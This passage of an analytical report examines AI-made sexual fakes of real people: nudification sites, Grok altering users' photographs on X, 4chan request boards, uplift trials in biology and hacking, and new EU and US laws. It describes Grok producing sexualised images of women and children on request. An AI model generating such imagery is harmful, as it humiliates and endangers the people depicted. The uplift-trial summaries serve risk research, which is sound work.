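| Distribution | Social networks, messaging apps, dedicated websites | Carry the picture to an audience |
| Discovery | Search engines, advertising, app stores, deepfake communities | Lead people to the tools |
| Infrastructure | Hosting and sign-in services, platforms where developers share models | Keep the tools running |
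| Payment | Card processors, cryptocurrency services | Let operators earn money |

Fakes are easy to make mostly because of the interface (the website, app or chat window through which a person uses a model). Someone who downloads an open-weight model may need days to learn how to use it, while someone who uses the same model through an upload button needs to learn nothing. The interface therefore determines who can make a fake, though the fake's quality still depends on the model.

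Misuse is also easier for pupils when the tools are easy to find. In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites that could make sexual images from photographs of real people. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had over 9 million. If ISD added up the sites' separate totals, the combined figure counts people who visited several sites more than once. Many visitors also presumably left without making anything.

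About half of all visits to the ten largest sites were direct, for instance from people who typed in the address. A quarter came from search results and 16% from links on other websites. Less than 4% came from social media, but that was still 5.8 million visits in three months, including 1.8 million from YouTube.

Age checks rarely prevent access. Of the 163 sites ISD could open from the UK, only two verified that users were adults. Another 61 asked visitors to click to confirm that they were 18, and the remaining 100 had no age check.

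Money may be more of an obstacle for a 14-year-old. Sites typically give new users one to five free images, according to ISD. But the free nudes offered by sites in the 2024 study were blurred or had a large watermark, so users may still have had to pay for the first usable picture.

The other links keep the sites in business but don't make them much easier to use. About three-quarters of the 181 sites relied on one of two companies to deliver their pages, and ISD does not suggest that either company knew what it was supporting. Many sites also had the same owners. A closer look at 28 of them found at least 12 groups that seemed to be under common control. Card payment buttons often led to cryptocurrency services, which makes it harder for card companies to notice these merchants and cut them off. One site claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions to people who brought in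 customers.

Ding and colleagues knew of no study that connects nudification apps with the models they run on, and the apps' operators don't disclose this information. This gap matters for the argument about frontier developers because an operator could be using an altered open-weight model or paying for access to someone else's model.

The models may well be small enough to fall below the computing thresholds in the Californian and European rules. Puri estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of abuse, including sexual extortion and voice-cloning fraud, and found that consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. The estimate assumes that small models are good enough, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. The assumption looks safe for fake nudes, which people were already making in 2019.

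### Grok and the photographs already on X

Users of a nudification site have to find the site and supply a photograph. At the end of 2025, Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, made both steps unnecessary. Its developer, xAI, is one of the twelve companies with a frontier safety framework. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X gave its users a feature that could alter real photographs to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions.

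A user could reply to a picture a woman had posted, tag Grok and describe the change they wanted. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. In the supply-chain map's terms, one product handled both creation and distribution. ISD found threads where the requests became increasingly degrading. Some requests weren't sexual, such as one to dress a woman in a niqab.

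The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X, and classified them with the help of AI. The group judged 12,995 of the 20,000 to be sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled up from there:

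12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 1%. The figure for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

The bigger uncertainty is what the images showed, because "sexualised" covered pictures of people in bikinis as well as nudes. According to a machine-written summary, Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not examine the requests or original photographs, or determine who had consented. Some of the pictures may have shown invented people, or users who had edited photos of themselves. Three million is therefore not a count of NCII. However, the sample also left out anything that users made with Grok but never posted on X.

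The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative count, limited to women, and found that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images. The Decoder gives the period as nine days, so this lower figure averages 200,000 a day.

On 9 January xAI restricted the feature to paying users. Journalists soon found that people who didn't pay could still edit images through Grok's website and app, according to Ding and colleagues. On 14 January the company added technical restrictions on edits that undressed people. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to another machine-written summary, Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. A day later, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million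 sexualized images*.

ISD searched X for posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, and found over 428,000 between November 2025 and the start of April 2026. Most dated from the two weeks up to 11 January. Users still posted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok seemed to have stopped complying by then. The restrictions probably explain part of the fall, but press attention faded over the same months, and some users may have moved to other tools.

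Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and the European Union followed in late January. Some governments, including Malaysia's, banned Grok, and some lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the images.

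The episode is better evidence that these images are easy to make than that peers make them, because neither count recorded whether users knew the people in the pictures, and the targets included Taylor Swift and Sweden's deputy prime minister. But a tool that will undress a pop star on request will do the same to a classmate who has posted a selfie. One image the campaign group found was an edited version of a selfie that a child had taken before school.

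The Grok case also shows that frontier developers' own products can make misuse easy, which was one doubt about the case against those developers. Grok did so for 16 days, until the restrictions of 14 January. Since a plainly worded reply was enough, an unskilled tester with an ordinary photograph would probably have found the problem before the launch. People had also used chatbots from OpenAI and Google to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, according to a WIRED report cited by Ding and colleagues.

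### Request boards and the people who still have the skill

Some people who want a fake nude post a photograph on a forum and ask a stranger to make it, without using any AI tool themselves. In June 2026 Cui and colleagues published a study of one such board on 4chan, where nearly everyone posts anonymously. They collected its archived threads for 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March, and used a series of automatic classifiers to identify AI-made sexual images of real people. They counted 24,105 items, about a third of them videos.

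In 55.8% of the items, the target was not a celebrity. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that nudification has spread from public figures to people in users' own social circles. But the comparison can't establish such a shift because, as they mention, the earlier work studied a site that allowed only celebrity targets. Private individuals may well have become more common targets, since one photograph is now enough.

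The 55.8% figure is informative on its own, but it depends on software for recognising famous faces, which correctly classified 88 of 100 test images. If the software had the same error rate on the items on the board, and every error was a celebrity it failed to recognise, the true share would be about 44%. The researchers also counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, which lowers the figure, because an influencer with 12,000 followers may also be targeted by classmates.

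A requester may not know a target who isn't famous, since he could have copied a stranger's picture from Instagram. There is some direct evidence that requesters know their targets. A few of the people who made fakes on the board accepted only private individuals as targets, and some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. ISD found 4chan users who asked for fakes of sisters and cousins. One wanted pictures of a teacher to endanger her job, and another planned to leak a fake into a woman's group chat while she was in a fragile state. But in ISD's collection of almost 110,000 posts from many platforms, only 45 referred to "my girlfriend" as the target and 30 to "my ex". Most posters don't say how they know the target, so nobody can tell what share of these cases is peer misuse.

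Prolific posters on the board also complicate the picture of ordinary people using apps. Cui and colleagues identified 61 active providers, users who posted under a name and had each posted at least five fakes. Together they posted 4,981 items, and the busiest posted 780. They both answered and attracted requests, and they had started the five threads with the most requests. Some offered free fakes to advertise paid work elsewhere.

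It is less clear how heavily production depends on this small group. Their items make up 21% of the fakes, but 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so the other 79% could have come from the same people posting without their names or from hundreds of others.

Many of the makers seem to have been skilled. They worked mostly with open-weight models, often with add-ons fine-tuned for sexual content. Many of these cases may therefore fall outside low-skill peer misuse, even if the requester knew the victim. Making an app harder to misuse would not stop a skilled stranger with his own copy of a model.

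Requesters can't count on getting what they want, however. Of 16,876 requests on the board, three-quarters of them for private individuals, 22.6% received a match. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found a far lower rate on a different 4chan board between June and November 2025, where 62 of 17,702 requests for images (0.35%) got a response. On that board, identifiable requests for celebrities outnumbered those for private individuals by 6,098 to 190.

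The boards' different customs may explain much of the contrast, but the methods differ too. Medeiros and colleagues read only the text of posts, so they would not have counted a photograph of a classmate as a private target if no name was attached. Cui and colleagues compared faces and counted a request as met if any fake of the same person appeared in the thread, even one made for another reason. At either rate, the boards are much less dependable than a website that delivers a picture in seconds.

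Medeiros and colleagues also looked at six Reddit groups devoted to sexual AI content, whose users seemed closer to ordinary app customers. They discussed 54 commercial nudification apps, and two-thirds of the posts and comments that mentioned one contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster credits for more images. On 4chan, where hobbyists preferred to run models themselves, 30% of reactions to links to such products were negative.

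Of 71 named 4chan users who began posting their own fakes during the study, 40 had previously been in contact with someone who gave instructions or shared tools. Those 40 might have learned anyway, but help was clearly available to beginners who asked.

People who lack the skill can also hire someone on a mainstream freelance site. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on a large freelance marketplace, where three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Many catered to adult subscription sites, so their customers may have wanted an invented model to earn money with rather than a fake of someone they knew.

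Forums are easier to study than apps because the posts are public. A pupil who uploads a yearbook photo to a website and sends the result to one group chat leaves no public posts for researchers to count. Forum studies may therefore overstate the importance of skilled strangers relative to unskilled classmates with an app.

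## How much difference AI makes to an unskilled person

Even a very easy-to-use app makes little difference if its users would otherwise have done the same harm another way. Premise 3 holds that without AI, there would be fewer cases of low-skill peer misuse or less damage from it. The best methods for testing this kind of claim come from research on biological weapons and hacking, where researchers have run careful experiments with unskilled people.

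### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from an AI tool. The simplest way to measure it is as a difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate at baseline.

If 30 of 100 people complete a task with the tool and 10 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Some researchers report the ratio instead, which here is a threefold increase. Ratios can be misleading when success is rare, because a rise from 1% to 3% is also threefold but is only 2 points.

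A randomized trial measures success rates with and without AI at the same time. Researchers recruit people who lack the relevant skill, decide in advance what will count as success, and randomly assign each person to a group. One group gets the AI tool and the other gets the baseline, usually an internet connection with AI services blocked. Both groups have the same task and amount of time, and ideally the people who mark the results don't know who was in which group. Assignment is random because, if participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick AI, and the effect of their motivation could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

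### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six had only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

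The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

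The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial also tested models that are now old. One of its researchers, in reflections published by METR (2026), says AI companies released four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. He recommends repeating such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but he thinks finding people who can run them is a bigger obstacle than money.

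*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, suggests that the models contributed to the poor results. Lack of practical skill may explain fewer of the failures than the original analysis implied. In that analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right DNA fragments for the assembly task, and only 12 of them (21%) made the right product. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and only 29 ended up using the right fragments with the right method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

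Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Uplift would probably be greater if the trial were repeated today, though we can't know how much greater without repeating it.

### Newer trials in biology

Beginners gain far more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models from mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets, without AI and with at most 30 minutes per question, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

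The design was less strict than the laboratory trial's, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern rather than at random. But the effect is large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares it with the laboratory result and suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

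In many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the AI models scored higher on their own than the novices using them. The novices asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. Newer models would therefore probably raise scores, at least for novices willing to copy the answer.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and a consultancy in which non-experts planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used AI from the start and another worked without it. A third wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, so the researchers could measure how much AI helped with writing a plan separately from how much it helped with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers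 confirmed a substantial uplift from AI only for radiological weapons.

This result, published in July 2026, concerns plans on paper and comes from tests before a model's release. Gupta and colleagues warn that it doesn't describe the model as the public would use it. The trial is still relevant to peer misuse because of the people it excluded. Participants in the chemical, biological or radiological exercises needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left out people with no skill at all, a group that would include most pupils who make fake nudes.

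Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest and smallest trial, which compared novices using the company's open-weight model Beam with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. Each group had ten people, most participants scored zero, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A trial this small can detect only very large effects. If nobody in one group succeeds, at least five people in the other must succeed for the difference to be significant on the usual two-sided test.

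### From advice to finished work in cybersecurity

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of novice hackers, which quickly became outdated. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three series of hacking challenges. Half the participants had access to AI chatbots from 2025. Almost nobody finished the two harder series, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically skilled people. Most of the estimates of AI's effect were not statistically significant.

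RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents that were publicly available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had up to eight hours. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the person at the keyboard did little more than deal with stalled programs. The original trial's finding that the harder challenges were too hard for novices was therefore obsolete before RAND published it in May.

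RAND's researchers operated the agents themselves in the retest, so it was not a randomized trial. A real beginner would first have to install an agent, and a real company might notice the attack and respond. But the difference between chatbots and agents helps explain why the trials disagree. A beginner has to carry out a chatbot's advice and can still fail when pipetting or typing commands, whereas an agent does the work itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

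Image tools, like agents, do the task for the user. A pupil who uploads a photograph to a nudification site gets a finished picture rather than instructions for making one. The laboratory trial therefore provides little evidence about peer misuse, even though it is the most careful of the five studies. A trial with fake images would almost certainly find a large uplift over ordinary photo editing, because nearly everyone can upload a photograph, while few people can paint a realistic body by hand.

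Any one of these numbers is easy to overinterpret. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of uplift trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, and that people who rely on the results often don't know when they no longer apply. The same model could produce a large uplift among pupils and none among professional photo editors, who can already do the work.

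### The people who would never have tried

Everyone in an uplift trial tries to do the task. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Such a trial can measure how many of the people who attempt a task succeed, but not how many would attempt it outside the trial, where nobody pays or assigns them to.

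The number of cases depends on both:

cases = people with access × share who attempt × share who succeed.

In an invented example with a million pupils, 0.1% try to make a fake nude of a classmate before an easy tool exists, and 20% of those who try get a picture good enough to pass around. After the tool arrives, 1% try and 95% of those succeed.

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Increase |
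|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with access | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| Share who attempt | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times |
| Share who succeed | 20% | 95% | 4.75 times |
| **Cases** | **200** | **9,500** | **47.5 times** |

A perfect randomized trial of this tool would measure an uplift of 75 percentage points, to 4.75 times the baseline. A prediction based on that figure would be 950 cases, a tenth of the true number, because the trial could not measure the increase in attempts.

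If 20% of people who try to make a fake nude already succeed without the tool, better tools can raise the success rate fivefold at most. The share of people who try has much more room to grow if it starts at 0.1%. With biological weapons, almost no untrained person could succeed today. If AI raised that success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the number of successful attacks would rise a thousandfold even if no more people tried. It therefore makes sense for trials of weapons uplift to concentrate on success, but the same design would miss much of what matters about fake nudes because it wouldn't measure how many more people try.

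Attempts and success also influence each other, because many people don't start something they expect to fail at. A tool that makes success likely will therefore attract people who would never have opened a photo editor. The cybersecurity trial provides slight evidence of this. Novices gained most from AI on the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If AI can motivate paid volunteers to continue a hacking exercise, it may well also motivate a bored teenager to keep trying to alter a photograph.

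The newcomers may be less persistent than those who would have tried anyway. A pupil who has spent a weekend learning to edit pictures has shown some determination, but one who is curious after seeing an advertisement may give up when asked to pay. In the example, the success rate among newcomers might therefore be below 95% on a site that charges.

The formula counts cases, but harm also depends on how many victims each case has and how badly each is hurt. More success doesn't translate directly into more harm in biology either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters imagined a future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

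### What is marginal risk?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful framework for applying these ideas to sexual images. It examines the marginal risk of releasing open-weight models. Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do with older technology, closed models or some other point of comparison. It is broader than uplift because it also accounts for society's defenses.

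The framework has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues worked through for NCII:

| Step | Application to NCII |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals or online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| Describe the existing risk | People made such images in Photoshop for years, and by 2020 users of a bot on a messaging app had made over 100,000 |
| Describe existing defences | The software had already spread widely, though platforms could remove the images |
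| Look for evidence of added risk | Users can adapt open models to depict a specific person, and once someone shares an adapted model, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop |
| Ask how easy new defences would be | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone or laptop, but action against specially adapted models and against distribution is feasible |
| State the uncertainties | Better safeguards on future models would not affect those already released |

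"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open-weight models posed "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning risk beyond what existing technology already posed, and that defending against it seemed hard. The paper judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low at the time. It also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies it assessed had not completed all the steps in its framework for assessing marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen without checking whether the same information is on the internet.

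Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about NCII is plausible, but it rests on press reports and on what the software can do. They did not estimate how many extra images or victims there were. They also contrasted open models with closed ones, whose developers could enforce limits on sexual images. That contrast looks weaker because xAI failed to enforce such limits on Grok.

### The photo-editing objection

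One objection to premise 3 is that AI is only the latest tool for an old kind of cruelty, since people were faking nudes with photo-editing software long before generative AI, and a pupil without the patience to learn the software could ask a friend.

The baseline for a 14-year-old is what that 14-year-old would have managed without AI, which for most was probably a crude collage. The objection that tools for making fakes already existed assumes that everyone could use them. Hiring a specialist took money, and asking a friend for help meant revealing the plan.

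AI also makes a difference to people who can edit pictures well, because it saves them time. Suppose an experienced editor needs an hour for each convincing fake. Making 350, the number in the Lancaster case, would take 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks. The faster nudification sites take 15 seconds a picture, so making the same number would take about an hour and a half. An editor working by hand would probably have stopped after one or two victims.

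The objection is stronger for damage. A crude collage can humiliate a girl too, since a picture can hurt even when everyone knows it is fake. If realism adds little to the harm, AI matters mainly because it increases the number of images and of people making them. Researchers can't measure those increases without knowing how many pupils made fakes by hand before 2017, and the surveys of teenagers described above don't go back that far.

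Critics of AI companies also have to choose their baseline with care, because the answer depends heavily on the date:

| Baseline | What AI tools add for an unskilled pupil |
|---|---|
| Photo editing in 2015 | A great deal: realistic pictures, in seconds, without practice |
| The simple undressing apps of 2019 to 2021 | Better pictures, more choice of sites and lower prices |
| Nudification sites today | Little or nothing for someone who already uses such a site, but possibly a lot for someone who would never look for one |

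OpenAI's framework, which compares its models with the tools of 2021, would use the middle row. A developer can almost always conclude that its product adds little if it picks the last row. Critics who pick the first row can blame the product for changes that happened before it existed.

### Is malice the real constraint?

Perhaps few people abuse their acquaintances because few want to. If so, a tool that makes abuse easier would change little, since it can't make people want to harm someone.

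The history of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, gives this objection some support. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. Many people had expected a surge after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because chatbots write fluent emails at almost no cost. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses.

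Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what held phishers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately make their messages easy to recognise as scams so that only the most gullible people reply. Such scammers have little use for better prose. An AI tool that is very good at a task can still have little effect on crime if that task was never the difficult part.

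Making the picture used to be the hard part for a pupil who wanted a fake nude. The pupil already has the photograph and a group chat full of people who know the victim, whereas a phisher also needs web addresses, a list of targets and a way to collect the money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect inexperienced opportunists to adopt tools that require little expertise, and they list a wider pool of attackers among the factors that increase harm.

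Pupils also vary in how much they want to hurt a classmate. A few would do it even if it took a great deal of time and money, and most would never do it. Others would do it for a laugh or out of curiosity if it took two minutes and they didn't think much about the consequences. An easy tool reduces the malice needed to act, so these pupils can hurt someone without becoming any crueller. AI probably affects the most determined offenders least, because they would have found a way without it.

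The objection is still partly right, because a boy who can't make a fake image may spread a rumour or pass on a real photograph instead. The harm AI adds is the harm of the fake minus the harm of what he would have done without it. That difference could be negative if he would otherwise have leaked a real nude. If he would have got bored and done something else, AI is responsible for nearly all of the harm.

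### Apps, chatbots and shared responsibility

A frontier developer can accept all this and reply that nudification apps cause the harm, so its own products make no difference. This reply does not refute premise 3, which is about AI in general and so includes the apps. But the argument's conclusion is about frontier developers, so it matters how much their own products contribute.

How much misuse a chatbot prevents by refusing depends on how many people go on to find another tool. If a mainstream chatbot refuses 1,000 pupils who ask for a fake nude of a classmate, and 900 of them then find an app that works, the refusals have prevented 100 cases. If only 300 find one, the refusals have prevented 700. Nobody seems to know which figure is closer to the truth, and the fall in requests to Grok isn't enough to work it out.

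Many pupils would probably give up after a refusal. To use an app, a pupil has to know that such apps exist, find one, trust it and perhaps pay. He has to do none of this with a chatbot that is already on his phone for homework. Mainstream products therefore matter most by increasing the share of people who try, since they put the opportunity in front of millions who weren't looking for it. People who try out of curiosity or impulse are also the most likely to stop at a refusal.

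Another weakness of the developer's argument is that it overlooks the combined effect that similar products can have. If one of ten chatbots that make fake nudes on request stops doing so, its users can switch to the other nine, and the number of victims barely changes. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own product adds almost nothing, because it assumes the others will carry on. But if all ten stopped, there might be far fewer victims.

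Reflection AI's trial used a rival open-weight model as the baseline, so the company could test whether Beam adds to the risk that already exists. That is a sensible question before a release. But if every developer compares its model only with the one released before it, each increase may look harmless while the total uplift over an ordinary internet search becomes very large.

Critics have good grounds for saying that AI tools as a group make a large difference to peer misuse, but much weaker grounds for saying that any single frontier product does, except perhaps one that complies with requests that its competitors refuse.

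### Evidence on attempts

Researchers cannot ethically tell people to abuse someone they know, or give half a school an undressing app and count the victims. At most, they could measure success on a harmless substitute, such as an innocent edit to a picture of a consenting adult. They have to rely on observation to learn how many people attempt actual abuse, and Goldstein and Sastry note that records of misuse are skewed because people try to hide what they are doing.

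Surveys can provide some of the evidence. Thorn found that 2% of American teenagers admit to having made a deepfake nude, but that figure counts only those who succeeded. If 95% of attempts succeed, about 2.1% of teenagers have tried, and if half succeed, 4% have. Asking respondents whether they had ever tried and failed would distinguish these cases. Even then, a single survey would provide no comparison with the time before these tools existed.

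Request boards come closer to measuring attempts and success together. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, fewer than a quarter of requests found a match. But nobody knows how many visitors decided against posting, so the share who attempt is unknown. Requesters also relied on other users' skill, so their success rate doesn't apply to people who use apps themselves.

AI companies have better data because they can see the requests they refuse. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* describes a review of 832 accounts, 67.3% of which had used AI for tasks such as developing malicious software. The reviewers concluded that a growing number of attackers use AI and that less sophisticated ones now carry out steps that used to require technical knowledge. This fits the idea that easier tools bring in more people. But the number of attackers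 found using AI would also rise if experienced hackers had switched to it from older tools, or if the company had become better at catching them. The review is also about cyberattacks, in which attackers need not know their victims, rather than misuse against peers.

Stronger evidence could come from changes that companies and governments make for their own reasons. When a government blocks a product for a month, or a company withdraws a feature in some countries but not others, researchers can compare reports from schools before and after the change, in places it affected and places it didn't. Malaysia's temporary ban on Grok was one such opportunity, although pupils could have got round the ban, and reports from schools miss most cases.

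A company could also run a randomized trial that discourages misuse. After refusing users' requests, it could show a random half of those users a warning about the law and the harm to victims, then count how many in each half try again. Nobody would be assigned to abuse anyone, and the result would show how easily people give up. The company would still not know how many of those who stopped had opened another app.

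## What laws, platforms and developers already do

The fourth premise is that existing laws and safeguards leave a gap that developers could help to close. The missing threshold in frontier safety frameworks would matter little if legislators, app stores and the developers' own product teams already had peer misuse under control. Legislators, at least, had done a lot to address fake nudes by December 2026.

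### The European ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets out the ban. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

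A nudification app breaks the rule because making such material is its purpose. Chatbots and image editors have other purposes, so their providers (the companies that put them on the market) break the rule only if three things are true:

1. It is reasonably foreseeable that the product will make such material, and users can reproduce the result.
2. Users can get it without "significant technical modification".
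3. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second condition comes close to the idea of low-skill misuse. If a pupil can get a fake nude of a classmate from an image editor with a plain request, the provider's only defence is the quality of its safeguards. If a programmer has to retrain the model first, the original provider is probably not in breach, but anyone who turns the retrained model into an undressing app would be. The ban sets no minimum for severity or computing power, and it covers small models as well as frontier ones, so it fits peer misuse much better than California's SB 53 or the EU's own Code of Practice.

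Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. The regulation's introductory notes suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

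Nobody yet knows what counts as "sufficiently" unlikely. The Commission has drafted guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item written by AI.

The ban does not cover partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. Many of the pictures Grok made at the start of the year showed women in bikinis, so the ban would not have covered a large part of the best-known case of mass image abuse. The ban also does not cover fakes that humiliate without sexual content, such as the Pikesville recording.

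The ban probably does not cover the pupil either. It applies to people who use AI to make such material only if they are "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional use. A boy who uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate for fun would then be subject only to his country's criminal law and his school's rules.

Formally, the AI Act binds providers wherever they are based (see the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), but its fines do little to deter an operator whom nobody can identify.

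The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned in April that a ban could make open-source developers liable for what other people did with their models. The final text partly addresses this concern. When users get round the safeguards, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. A developer that has published a model's parameters may have to do very little, since it can't repair copies on other people's computers.

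### Removal duties in America and Britain

The American Take It Down Act applies later, once someone has made and posted the image. It makes publishing NCII a crime and requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection regulator, has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

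Forty-eight hours is a long time in a school, where a whole year group can see a picture in one evening. The victim also has to know that the picture exists and where it is. If pupils pass it from phone to phone, there may be no public page to report.

The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests to remove intimate images or offer no way to make them. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting such complaints in September. No lawsuit or fine over the duty to remove these images seems to have followed by early December.

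In May the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It objected that the companies had given victims no process for requesting removal. It didn't object to the undressing itself under the Act, because the Act bans publishing the images but not the tools. In principle, a company could meet the Act's removal duty by adding a request form and go on selling fake nudes. In its template letter, the FTC also mentions the general law against unfair or deceptive practices, which might allow action against the tools, and makes clear that it had reached no formal finding against any of the companies.

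In other letters, the FTC urged technology firms to share hashes, digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise copies of a known image. The Record reports that the FTC wants firms to send hashes of images of minors to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and those of adults to another non-profit. This could spare a girl from reporting the same picture to every platform. But if the boy runs her photograph through an app again, the new fake will have a different hash.

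Prosecutors have also used the Act against entire sites. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos. TechSpot reports that prosecutors called this the first domain seizure under the Act. The people depicted included legislators and heads of state, so the seizure probably did little to help students targeted by their classmates.

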